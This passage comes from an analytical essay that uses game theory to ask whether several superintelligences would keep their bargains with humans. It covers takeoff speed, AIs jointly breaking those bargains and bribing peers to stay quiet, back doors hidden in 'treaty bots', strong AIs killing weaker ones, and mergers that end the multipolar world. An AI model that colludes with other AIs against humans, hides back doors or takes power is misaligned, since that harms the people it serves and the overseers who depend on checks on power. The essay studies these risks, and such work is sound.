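Chan and colleagues agree that growth in computing power may have inflated the estimates of r. They add that, on the limited data available, an explosion is impossible if research experiments need ever more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more, which might slow progress too.

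On the other side, most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. They may also understate the value of capability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. AI research is also more like chess than geography, because an AI can generate its own data by changing some code, running it and seeing whether the result is better.

### What has changed since Assadi wrote

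Assadi also expected a gradual takeoff because AI's skills are so uneven. In his essay, last edited in January 2026, he wrote that AIs were not ready to fully replace even junior developers. He said they could not book a flight, change a light bulb or beat Pokémon, although some could write well about Chinese history and solve olympiad problems.

The Pokémon example was already out of date, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced in May 2025 that Gemini had finished *Pokémon Blue*. The remark about junior developers is now out of date too. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic had passed 80 percent by May 2026. Between March and August, the share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent.

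AI's skills are still uneven. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete in hours or days. But this unevenness is a poor reason to expect a gradual takeoff if AI research is among the first jobs that AIs master, because an AI could then automate the work of building its successor even if it couldn't do simple physical tasks. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be among the first, because the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it.

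AI capabilities have also kept growing quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, this time horizon at first doubled roughly every seven months, but since 2024 about every three. If that continued, by mid-2028 AIs would be able to complete tasks that take human experts several months, which would include many AI research projects. The best systems already complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, and on one AI safety problem they found better solutions than the experts had.

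*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in the year, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Chan and colleagues' September figure, a doubling every three months, is at least that fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds that progress has clearly sped up since the first reasoning models in 2024, though perhaps less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

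This evidence makes Assadi's 5 to 10 percent look low, because an explosion requires the automation of AI research, which is arriving quickly. It does much less to answer his main objection. Time horizons grew while companies were adding chips, so that growth doesn't show what r would be if the supply of chips were fixed.

### Why several companies may not become several superintelligences

The field currently looks crowded. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider, and far more open-weight developers. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

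The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on questions they haven't seen. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull further ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Chan and colleagues note that systems relevant to automating research are used inside companies first.

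An AI that is months behind can still be dangerous enough to count as a peer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a developer four months ahead has models with time horizons about 2.2 times as long as its rival's. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the same lead would make them only 1.5 times as long.

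In an intelligence explosion, the gap could grow much larger. Suppose two developers both follow the accelerating path that Chan and colleagues calculate, but one starts four months after the other. When the second developer starts, the leader's software is less than twice as efficient as the follower's. About 17 months after the leader starts, when its pace of progress has risen tenfold, its software is nearly twenty times as efficient as the follower's, even though the follower is still exactly four months behind.

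The follower might catch up eventually, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. It could also copy the leader's methods, and Chan and colleagues list the spread of technology as something that might preserve checks on power. But they also warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A superintelligence might likewise gain a decisive lead over rivals still in development before they can catch up.

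Governments could make it more or less likely that a superintelligence will have peers. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which would tend to keep developers at similar levels. They also warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except one it favored.

Assadi's 5 to 10 percent is therefore not the probability that a superintelligence will have no peers. Several AIs might emerge from an intelligence explosion together, and a slow takeoff could still end with one AI in charge, through conquest or merger. If the four providers of closed models each produced one superintelligence, all with different goals, each would have three peers, plus any from open-weight developers that kept up. If one of the four companies fell too far behind, each remaining superintelligence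 would lose one of those three peers.

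## How powerful the peers are, and whether they join in the breach

Three peers could protect humans well or hardly at all, depending on how much power each has over an AI that breaks its bargain. A peer's power is what it can withhold from that AI, such as trade, or inflict on it, such as an attack. The peer surplus S includes both.

Suppose S is again 10 units a year, but one strong peer accounts for 6 of them and four weak peers for 1 each. If all five react to a breach as in the earlier example, the AI will give humans up to 1.98 units a year. If one of the weak peers doesn't react, the limit drops to 1.78. If the strong one doesn't react, it drops to 0.79. Humans would therefore depend mainly on the strong peer, which may have its own bargain with humans that it wants to escape.

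The peers' power to attack also puts humans at risk. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one, but they warn that humans could die as bystanders if the AIs fought long wars. So a peer's threat to attack promise-breakers protects humans best if the peer never has to carry it out.

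### Law as a commitment by the powerful

Katja Grace's argument about law explains why powerful agents might side with weak ones. It starts with a lawless group in which nobody is stronger than all the others combined. The strongest coalition takes what it wants from everyone else. The constant conflict makes the group as a whole worse off, but whichever coalition is strongest at the moment profits from stealing, so it continues.

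Law stops strong agents from attacking weak ones if nearly everyone commits in advance to side with the victim. An attacker then faces a group much stronger than itself, so the victim's own strength hardly matters. The arrangement holds as long as a majority keeps the commitment. Grace weights that majority by power, so a thousand loyal but weak members are not enough if three strong defectors can defeat them.

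Powerful members have reasons to stay loyal. A member who wants to rob a minority has to secretly recruit a majority to switch sides at the same time. Anyone it approaches might report the plot, and has good reason to, since the loyal members may punish those who knew and kept quiet. Even if the plot were sure to succeed, its members would end up in a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, and everyone would more readily expect others to join in next time. Many of those who joined could then be in the next minority to be robbed.

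None of this depends on human nature, but Grace allows that empathy and conformity may also help keep the peace among humans, and AIs might lack both. Grace suggests testing this by looking at how societies treat those whom most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Grace had not looked into the question extensively, but had the impression that these groups usually fare much better than they would without law.

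An agent stronger than everyone else combined is a majority by itself and can ignore the law. Short of that, a few strong agents can conspire more easily than many. In Grace's example, three agents who together have as much power as the rest of the world would have less trouble organizing a takeover than millions of people would. But the gap in power between AIs and humans does no harm by itself. If there are enough powerful AIs, assembling a majority of them is as hard as it would be in a society of equals, unless the line between humans and AIs is so obvious that every AI expects the others to join a takeover.

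Made-up numbers can illustrate how much the size of the group matters. Suppose that all the AIs are equally strong and that each one the plotter approaches has a 10 percent chance of reporting the plot. In a group of three, the plotter needs one recruit for a majority, and the plot has a 90 percent chance of staying secret. In a group of eleven, it needs five recruits, and the chance falls to 59 percent. In a group of 101, it needs fifty, and the chance is about half of 1 percent. A few peers may deter a lone promise-breaker better than a crowd, because each is harder to replace, but a plotter can also recruit a majority of them much more easily.

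### When the audience takes part

The majority that Grace describes crushes an attacker. Peers that only do less business with a promise-breaker deter it less, and the deterrent weakens with every peer that joins in the breach.

Suppose there are eleven equally strong AIs. Each gains 1 unit a year from each of the other ten, and each owes humans 1 unit a year. Visibility times spillover (vq) is 0.2 and the discount factor δ is 0.99, as before. If only one AI stopped giving humans their unit, it would save 1 unit a year but lose 0.198 units from each of its ten peers, or 1.98 in all, so it keeps its bargain.

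Now suppose that k of the AIs break their bargains together and agree not to punish one another. Only the remaining 11 − k peers react, so each breaker loses 0.198 × (11 − k) units a year.

| AIs that break together | What each loses a year | Net result for each, after saving 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 |
| 5 | 1.188 | −0.188 |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 8 | 0.594 | +0.406 |
| 11 | 0 | +1 |

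A group of five AIs would hold back from breaking their bargains together, but a group of six would gain by it. If all eleven join, no peers are left to observe the breach, and each AI keeps the whole unit. The threshold of six is a majority of eleven only by coincidence. If vq were 0.5, a joint breach would be profitable only with at least nine members, and if it were 0.1, any AI could profitably break its bargain alone.

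A joint breach can also spread by itself. If five AIs have already stopped paying, a sixth that follows them saves 1 unit and loses 0.99, and a seventh loses even less. So five determined AIs could accept a small loss for a while, expecting the rest to follow. Very patient AIs would find this easy, because a few bad years matter little to them compared with an extra unit every year afterwards. Patience therefore doesn't protect humans against this kind of breach, as it does against one-time temptations.

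The eleven AIs therefore have two stable outcomes, one in which they all pay humans and one in which none do, and every AI that cares nothing for humans prefers the second. They keep paying because too few others might join a breach. If only four stopped paying, each would lose a net 0.386 units a year, and no fifth AI would want to join them. A careful plotter would recruit extra members in case some backed out, but each AI it approached might inform on the group. If that risk is 10 percent per AI, the chance of keeping the plot secret falls from 59 percent when five are approached to 35 percent when all ten are.

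AIs that have no bargains with humans can still help others break theirs. Suppose that only three of the eleven AIs have bargains with humans. If those three broke them together, each would save 1 unit a year but lose 1.584, so they keep their bargains. But if the other eight agreed to ignore the breach, the three would save 3 units a year between them, and could offer each of the eight up to 0.375 units a year in return. A peer that would have withdrawn only to punish the breach might well accept, because it would have lost something by withdrawing too. A peer that no longer trusts the three would want more, since the bribe doesn't make them safer to deal with.

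### AIs that would refuse to join

Some of the AIs might care about humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If there were only one, it probably wouldn't share them, but in a large population about a tenth would. They add that humans might keep some influence even if most of the AIs didn't share their values, as small states do by joining larger coalitions.

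Having a tenth of the AIs stay loyal isn't enough in the eleven-AI example. If one AI always stayed loyal, the other ten could break their bargains together and lose only 0.198 units each. Six AIs would have to stay loyal to make every joint breach unprofitable, or three if vq were 0.5. One loyal AI might still be useful as an informer, particularly if the others couldn't tell which one it was.

AIs that don't care about humans might still refuse to join in a breach because they distrust their would-be accomplices. Assadi takes two obstacles from bargaining theory that affect even fully rational agents. An AI may be unable to prove how strong it is without giving away an advantage, and it may be unable to bind itself to keep an agreement later. He doubts that AIs could solve this by sharing their source code, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They might jointly build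 a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated party might be unable to detect.

Assadi concedes that AIs without any coordination problems would have no reason to respect property rights, since those rights exist to solve such problems. His argument only requires that AIs coordinate imperfectly, but a joint breach requires much less than perfect coordination. Six AIs have to stop paying at about the same time, and after that each is better off staying in the breach whether or not it trusts the others.

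This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that accomplices keep dealing with each other as before. Suppose instead that each breaker also loses a tenth of its business with every other breaker, because each has seen what the others are capable of. If six broke their bargains, each would then lose 1.485 units a year, and even if all eleven did, each would gain only 0.01 units. So a modest amount of fear among the accomplices would protect humans almost completely. Assadi's main argument gives a reason for that fear.

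### AIs of different strengths

Assadi begins with a joint breach that US states could commit but don't. Non-federal property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they could easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would fear that their own property might be taken next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

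Alaska is a fairly weak test, because looting it would give each other American only about $3,000. Filan also pointed out that people from other states are in much the same position as Alaskans. AIs that do all the useful work would have less reason to see themselves in humans who do none.

Assadi answers that AIs will differ in strength. In his example, C AIs are the most capable, B AIs are in the middle, A AIs are the weakest of the AIs, and humans are weaker still. If the C AIs robbed the humans, the A AIs would notice that they were now at the bottom.

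Filan objected that the strong AIs could rob only those who produce nothing, which would not alarm the A AIs because they would still be doing useful work. Assadi replied that the A AIs will probably become obsolete one day too, while still owning whatever they have saved. They would then be in the same position as the humans, and would regret having helped set the precedent that those who produce nothing can be robbed.

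The argument depends on AIs continuing to replace each other. Filan found that plausible, but wondered whether AIs might eventually get as much as physically possible out of every atom. Assadi suggested that an AI could still lose its place then, because the economy would keep changing along with fashions and ways of organizing companies. Assadi also asked why upgrades couldn't keep humans useful forever if they could do so for old AIs. Filan expected AIs to be easier to upgrade, since their designers can plan for it, whereas humans didn't evolve to be upgraded.

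Some AIs might have nothing to fear from their successors. Filan imagined a world in which the smartest possible AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AIs make up the other 40 percent, and humans make up none of it. Assadi said the strong AIs might still leave humans alone, because robbing them could cause something like a general strike among the weaker AIs.

A literal strike would need organizing, and any weak AI that kept working could profit from the labor shortage. But Assadi also gave a version that needs no organizing, in which the weaker AIs no longer want to work for the same wages. Savings are worth less to an AI that may lose them, so each one would independently ask for more. If the strong AIs pay the weak ones 20 units a year and fear raises this by a tenth, robbing humans costs the strong AIs 2 units a year, and they will do it if the humans' property yields more than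 that.

Filan's next objection was that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the seized hardware. Americans who conquered Alaska could not so easily use it to make more Americans. In the example, copying limits how much the strong AIs can lose from a strike. If replacing all the weak AIs took an extra 1 unit a year, the strong ones would never give up more than that to keep them working, however frightened the weak ones were.

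Assadi replied that computers are much easier to destroy than land. Weak AIs that expected to lose everything could blow up their own data center, leaving nothing to steal. Filan thought owners would protect computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi said the opposite had happened so far, because early computers filled locked rooms while people now drop their laptops. But a laptop seems a poor guide to how well a superintelligence would guard the machines it runs on. Filan called it an open question, and Assadi agreed.

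His better reply, which Filan accepted, was that some simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small AIs better than large ones. If so, strong AIs that killed the small ones and took their hardware would have to build replacements.

If a superintelligence breaks a bargain with humans, its weakest peers have the most reason to fear being betrayed next, but they have the least cooperation to withhold in response. The strongest peers could stop the breach but have the least reason to. Humans would be safest with many AIs of intermediate power, strong enough to affect the outcome and still unsure of their own future.

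The AIs would also have to react early. Assadi borrows his reasoning from Martin Niemöller, the German pastor whose poem begins with other groups being taken away. According to Assadi, Niemöller supported Hitler at first and opposed the regime only when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. If the AIs waited that long, they would do nothing for the first victims.

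Filan also raised the danger that each AI might have a small chance, such as 0.5 percent, of robbing humans even though it was irrational. Once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one AI robbing humans would be about 5 percent with eleven AIs and 63 percent with two hundred. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that the other AIs might stop the first offender to protect the system. In the eleven-AI example, a single offender would not set off a collapse, because five AIs would have to rob humans before a sixth had reason to join them.

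### Why equals make a difficult audience

An AI that fears being the next victim of a breach is worried about the precedent. Peers might also withdraw because of what they learned from the breach about the AI that committed it, but the theory that reputation works through this kind of learning is much less reliable when the observers are equals.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives the central result. A long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but can see everything that happened before. If these opponents think there is even a small chance that the long-lived player always follows the policy it would most like to commit to, then a patient enough player can expect to do nearly as well in any equilibrium as if it had committed to that policy. The firm that wins its customers' trust by always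 working hard is one case.

The firm gives up only a limited amount to win that trust. Hard work earns it 2 per period from customers who trust it and nothing from those who don't. Customers trust it only if they think the chance of hard work is better than even. Suppose they start out 1 percent sure that the firm is the type that always works hard. Each time a distrustful customer sees hard work, that belief at least doubles, because the customer had put the chance of hard work at no better than even. After six doublings the belief is at least 64 percent, which is enough for customers to trust the firm. So a firm that always works hard meets at most six distrustful customers, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its average payoff is at least 1.88, whatever else the customers suspect about it.

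*Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1993) examines what happens when the opponent is also long-lived. Such an opponent may hold back because it fears how the AI will react later, even if it is sure that the AI will behave well.

Mailath and Samuelson give an example, adapted from Schmidt, that fits two superintelligences fairly well. One of them, the AI, can honor its agreements or break them. If it honors them and its peer deals with it fully, both get 10. If it honors them but the peer is guarded, the peer gets 9 and the AI loses 7. If cooperation collapses, each gets 1. The two have settled into a routine in which the peer alternates between full and guarded dealing. The peer is certain that the AI will honor its agreements as long as the routine continues, but sees a 10 percent chance that any change would make the AI stop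 cooperating forever.

The peer averages 9.5 by keeping to the routine. Dealing fully every time would give it 10 with a probability of 90 percent and at most 1 otherwise, an average of no more than 9.1, so it keeps to the routine. The AI averages only 1.5, although nobody doubts that it will honor its agreements. If it broke one, it would get 1 from then on. Its reputation is therefore worth half a unit per period, compared with 9 if its peer dealt with it fully, and would do little to deter it from breaking an agreement.

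Schmidt proved that the guarantee still holds in games of "conflicting interests", where the policy the reputation-builder would most like to commit to leaves the opponent with the least it can be forced to accept, so the opponent has no worse punishment to fear. Schmidt also showed that outside such games, apart from trivial cases, the guarantee can fail however much more patient the reputation-builder is. A chain store that wants rivals to believe it will fight anyone who enters its market is typically in a game of conflicting interests. The firm that wants customers to trust its work is not, because the customers gain from trusting it. A superintelligence that wants its peers to trust its word is more like the firm. Against a lasting opponent, the theory therefore supports a reputation for toughness more firmly than one for honesty.

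Even in games of conflicting interests, the reputation-builder has to be sufficiently more patient than its opponent. Cripps and Thomas found that the guarantee also holds when neither player discounts the future at all. Schmidt replied that this special case hides the role of relative patience, since the guarantee can fail when both players become more and more patient at similar rates. The economist Jimmy Chan studied players of comparable patience in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*. The opponent can test whether a player is really committed by lowering the player's payoff from acting committed. If the initial chance of real commitment is small enough, this testing can last so long that a reputation isn't worth building. Wolitzky classes this result as a folk theorem, meaning that almost any outcome remains possible, though in some special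 games reputation still determines the outcome.

Superintelligences might all be extremely patient, which makes them the difficult case. Each would also be trying to build a reputation while judging the others', and Mailath and Samuelson note that two players typically can't both get the payoff they would most like to commit to. Reputations could still work among equals, but a good outcome is only one possibility among many, so the learning theory loses its main advantage over the punishment theory.

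The guarantee can be restored if the AI's peers can learn how it punishes. If the AI sees their actions imperfectly, it will sometimes react to things they didn't do, and they will learn from those reactions over time. Peers that could inspect the AI's mind would learn how it punishes directly, but they would also learn whether it keeps its promises to them, so they would have less need to judge it by how it treated humans.

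Short-lived AIs may give a superintelligence more reason to keep its bargains than equals would. Companies replace their models every few months, and many agents exist only for a single task. A lasting superintelligence that relied on a stream of such AIs would be in much the same position as the firm with its customers, provided each new AI could see the superintelligence's full record before starting work. Each AI would have little labor to withhold, but together they might do as much of the superintelligence's work as the weaker AIs do in Filan's example.

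## How long the peers last

Peers can punish an AI for a breach only if they will deal with it again, and the calculations so far are based on the assumption that another year always follows. If every AI knew which year would be the last, a breach in that year would go unpunished. That could remove the reason to keep bargains in the year before, and so on back to the present.

### A known last year

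Economists call this the chain-store paradox, after an example that Reinhard Selten published in 1978. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates it with a chain of stores in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

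In the twentieth town the chain has nobody left to scare off, so it will share the market, and the competitor, knowing this, will open. Nothing that happens in the nineteenth town can change that, so a price war there would be pointless too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first, although common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a chain that had fought every competitor so far would not convince the next one that it would fight again.

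Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma unravels in the same way. Superintelligences that cooperated only for fear of retaliation would have no reason to cooperate in the last year, therefore none in the year before, and so on back to the present. They would stop cooperating immediately, and their peer surplus S would disappear, along with any reason to keep bargains with humans.

Suppose instead that some trade among the AIs stays profitable to the end. A boycott on behalf of humans would still unravel. In the last year, a peer would trade with any profitable partner, even one that had broken a bargain with humans, so a breach the year before would go unpunished.

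Peers that withdraw out of distrust, by contrast, have reason to avoid a dishonest partner even in the last year. An AI that breaks its bargain this year rather than next saves one more payment but loses one more year of business, which is worth 1.98 units in the base example. An AI that owed humans 1 unit a year would therefore keep paying until the final year, and humans would lose only one payment. This assumes that its peers keep dealing with it normally, although they have reason to be more careful as the end approaches.

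### What a small doubt changes

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed Selten's example by letting competitors suspect that the chain is a "tough" type that enjoys price wars. Suppose a competitor gains half a unit by sharing a market, loses half a unit in a price war and gets nothing by staying away. With n towns to go, it stays away if it thinks the chain has a greater than (1/2)ⁿ chance of being tough. With ten towns to go, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. If competitors start with that suspicion in a series of a hundred towns, the first 91 would stay away.

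This works because an ordinary chain gains by imitating the tough type, just as a calculating firm gains by imitating a hardworking one. Each time a competitor decides that opening is worthwhile and the chain responds with a price war, the probability competitors assign to the chain being tough at least doubles, so they can't test it many times.

The imitation breaks down near the end. Suppose the suspicion is 10 percent and three towns remain. The competitor opens, and an ordinary chain fights with probability one in three. If it fights, the suspicion rises to 25 percent and the next competitor hesitates. If it shares the market, everyone knows it is ordinary and the remaining competitors open too.

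Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result by supposing that the chain might follow a fixed rule of fighting. In one of their examples, competitors can earn three-quarters as much elsewhere as they would by sharing the market. A chain that always fights then faces at most 4 of them if the initial chance that it follows this rule is one in a thousand, and at most 14 if the chance is one in a billion.

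Both models are about toughness, but in a joint paper the four economists used the same device to explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. If peers thought there was even a small chance that a superintelligence simply kept its word, it might behave well until shortly before the end.

However, a superintelligence's peers may have reputations to protect too. When Kreps and Wilson let both sides be unsure about each other, each side kept fighting in the hope that the other would give in, as in a game of chicken. Equally powerful AIs might therefore suffer heavy losses testing each other.

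Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to common knowledge of the players' motives, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Kreps and Wilson add that reputation can work even if every competitor knows the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Such doubts could easily persist among AIs that only observe each other's behavior, but perhaps not among AIs that can inspect each other's minds.

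*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that early AIs may be about as hard to read as human brains, but that later ones might redesign themselves to be transparent. Perfectly transparent AIs could make binding agreements with each other, so they would have less need for reputations. Humans, who could not read the AIs' minds, might then lose the protection they had when AIs kept bargains to earn each other's trust.

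### An end that nobody can date

The AIs probably won't know in advance when the multipolar world will end. Suppose that each year it ends with probability h, the end risk. A peer that could punish a breach will exist next year with probability 1 − h, the year after with probability (1 − h)², and so on. The AI's calculation is therefore the same as before, with δ(1 − h) in place of δ.

An end risk of 5 percent lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9405. This reduces the limit on a one-time gain from 198 to 31.6 (0.9405 × 2 / 0.0595), but the limit on a yearly share only from 1.98 to 1.88.

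| End risk per year | Largest one-time gain the AI refuses | Largest yearly cost it will bear | Average years until the end | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 1.98 | No end | 100% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 1.98 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 98.5 | 1.96 | 100 | 37% |
| 5% | 31.6 | 1.88 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 7.6 | 1.58 | 5 | Almost none |

A higher end risk hardly changes the yearly limit, because the AI has to give humans their share only while its peers exist. The risk therefore reduces what the AI expects to give as well as what it could lose. But at an end risk of 5 percent a year, humans who expected a permanent share would receive it for 20 years on average. For the share to have an even chance of lasting a million years, a constant end risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million a year.

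End risk also makes the bargain more fragile while it lasts. With permanent peers, an AI that gives up 1 unit a year to keep the bargain turns down one-time gains of up to 98 units from breaking it. At an end risk of 5 percent, it turns down gains of only up to 14.8 units.

The yearly risk that the multipolar world ends may not stay constant. If it started at 1 percent and halved every fifty years, that world would have about a 48 percent chance of never ending. A permanent share therefore requires the risk to keep falling toward zero.

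Rasmusen warns against confusing a game that has a constant chance of ending each round with one that ends at an unknown date before a fixed deadline. With a constant chance, the expected time remaining is the same however long the game has lasted. With a deadline, the time remaining shrinks to zero, so cooperation can unravel as it does when the last year is known. AIs that were certain to merge at some point in the next thirty years would have such a deadline.

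### Conquest, successors and merged minds

The multipolar world could end by conquest or by merger. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a merger in which the AIs would build a single successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition.

Most of the AIs would probably not foresee a conquest, so they could treat it as a yearly risk. The conqueror would know more, but breaking its bargain with humans early might alert its peers, so it would probably honor the bargain until it was ready to attack. Humans could therefore learn little from its compliance about how long the arrangement would last.

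A merger is easier to foresee because the AIs have to agree to it. If all of them merged, no peers would remain to object if the new agent broke the bargain with humans. The bargain would survive only if one of the merging AIs insisted on including it in the new agent's goals. An AI that cared about humans might do that, but one that had kept the bargain only to protect its reputation with its peers would have no reason to.

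*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* links the idea of merging to early expectations that AIs would have compact, readable goals. Two such AIs could check each other's goals and combine them reliably. Current systems look more opaque, which would make this harder.

Assadi told Filan that merging seemed stupid to him. Developers can average the parameters of two models of the same size, but he did not see why anyone would want to. He thought it would be far more useful to simulate a potential business partner in a thousand situations to see whether it would cheat. His objection is mainly that a merged mind would have no obvious use, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to merge in order to stop competing. AIs could do that by training a new system together instead of averaging their parameters.

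One party could hide a back door in such a system, as Assadi fears with treaty bots. He also thinks that sharing a neural network's parameters may give AIs little advantage over humans, since others can scan human brains too. According to the post on commitment, an AI could also secretly change something in its surroundings before making its mind transparent.

The post also considers an arbitrator that would only check whether AIs meant their promises. It would have to stay much more capable than the AIs it checked, even as they improved, so it might take more resources than the agreements were worth. But the AIs could watch each other build it, and might need it only during an unstable early period. The world would remain multipolar under such an arbitrator, because the AIs would keep their separate goals and resources.

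These obstacles make an early merger less likely. But if later AIs become more transparent, as the post suggests they might, merging will become easier. The end risk might then fall as the AIs learn to defend themselves against conquest, and later rise again as they learn to trust each other.

### New generations in the audience

Peers can also be replaced one at a time without ending the multipolar world. In Kreps and Wilson's main model, each competitor decides only once but sees everything the chain store did before. The result would be the same if a single competitor returned in every town. Turnover among peers therefore need not weaken a reputation, as long as newcomers learn the full record.

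If its peers don't last, the AI can have much less reason to keep paying humans. Suppose that each year a tenth of the peers are replaced by newcomers who neither know nor care that it stopped paying. Its losses from the breach then shrink by a tenth each year, while it still saves the humans' full share. The most it will pay humans falls from 1.98 units a year to about 0.18. A 10 percent chance each year that all its peers will disappear would lower that maximum only to 1.78, because the AI could stop paying once they were gone anyway, so breaching earlier would save it only the payments up to that point.

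The superintelligence may also expect a successor of its own. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, notes that concern for reputation stops motivating people as they near retirement, and studies whether a market for firms' names can help. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, separates a firm's identity from the people who run it, so its reputation can outlive them.

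In the base example, an AI in its final year could sell its name and business to a successor. If it had broken its bargain with humans, the successor would earn 2 units less every year, which would reduce the sale price by up to 198 units. The retiring AI would then be as careful as one that expected to last forever, if buyers could find out about the breach.

Assadi argues that AIs will protect obsolete owners because they expect to become obsolete themselves. This argument also has a last-period problem. If everyone knew which generation of AIs would be the last, that generation would have no successors to fear and could rob its predecessors, unless something else restrained it, such as a strike by weaker AIs. Those predecessors would expect to lose their property whatever they did, so they would gain nothing by sparing humans.

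Assadi suggested that fashions and ways of organizing companies could keep changing after science was finished. That would help preserve the reason to keep bargains, because no generation of AIs could be sure it was the last. He also speculated that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, in which case even the last generation would not want a rule that those who don't work lose their property. Filan replied that people building AIs would prefer them not to want to retire.

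### Why a good name can wear out

Even if the peers last forever, an AI's reputation among them may fade if they see its conduct only imperfectly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove this in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* for reputations based on doubt about a player's type. One unreliable report of bad conduct is weak evidence, so a well-regarded player can cheat occasionally with almost no harm to its reputation. Over time, though, the other players learn from the reports that it isn't the type that never cheats.

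Detecting occasional cheating can take a long time. Suppose honest conduct produces a good report 90 percent of the time, and cheating does so 30 percent of the time. An AI that cheats in one dealing out of twenty gets good reports 87 percent of the time. Observers who start with even odds that it is completely honest would need about a thousand reports, on average, to become 99 percent sure that it isn't. If it cheated in one dealing out of five, they would need about 75.

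The theorem assumes that the player's type never changes, that any conduct can produce any report, and that enough reports would reveal how often the player cheats. It applies to conduct that a calculating player would not choose in a single round, such as paying humans only to protect its reputation. The main version assumes short-lived observers, but Cripps and colleagues extend it to some cases with long-lived ones.

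If peers are certain to see every breach, a reputation for always keeping promises can last forever, because a single lapse would destroy it. Cooperation can continue even after doubt about type fades. The players then settle into behavior they could have sustained without that doubt, which might still include punishing those who betray humans.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps others uncertain about what type of player they face. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, study a long-lived player who may be replaced by a different one without anyone noticing. The player's reputation can remain valuable whatever has happened before, if the player is patient enough, replacements are rare enough and there are enough possible types.

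A superintelligence that sometimes rewrote its own mind could create this kind of doubt, since its peers would not know whether they were still dealing with the same agent. But after betraying humans, it could also claim that the responsible part of its mind was gone, and its peers might resume dealing with it sooner.

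## Whether peers can see how humans are treated

An AI's reputation suffers only if its peers find out that it broke its bargain with humans. In the base example, each peer has an even chance of finding out (v = 0.5), and the AI will give up at most 1.98 units a year to keep the bargain. If that chance falls to 0.1, the limit drops to 0.396 units, and the AI breaks a bargain that requires it to give up 1 unit a year. It keeps that bargain only if each peer has a better than one in four chance of finding out.

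*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gives a similar condition for groups whose members help only those who have helped others. The chance of knowing a partner's record, multiplied by the benefit of being helped, must exceed what the helper gives up. If the helper gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 5, members need to know their partners' records more than a fifth of the time.

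### Who sees what

With a perfect public record, every peer sees everything that every AI does. Wolitzky points out that cooperation then needs no more patience in a large group than in a small one, but finds it hard to imagine a large community where everyone sees everything.

A noisy public signal is a report that all the peers see but that may be wrong, such as a published index of how humans are doing. The peers can react together because they all see the same report, but they will sometimes punish an honest AI. Suppose the signal has a 50 percent chance of showing a breach that happened and a 10 percent chance of showing one that didn't. Breaking the bargain then raises the AI's risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points, and the most it will give humans falls from 1.98 units a year to 1.58.

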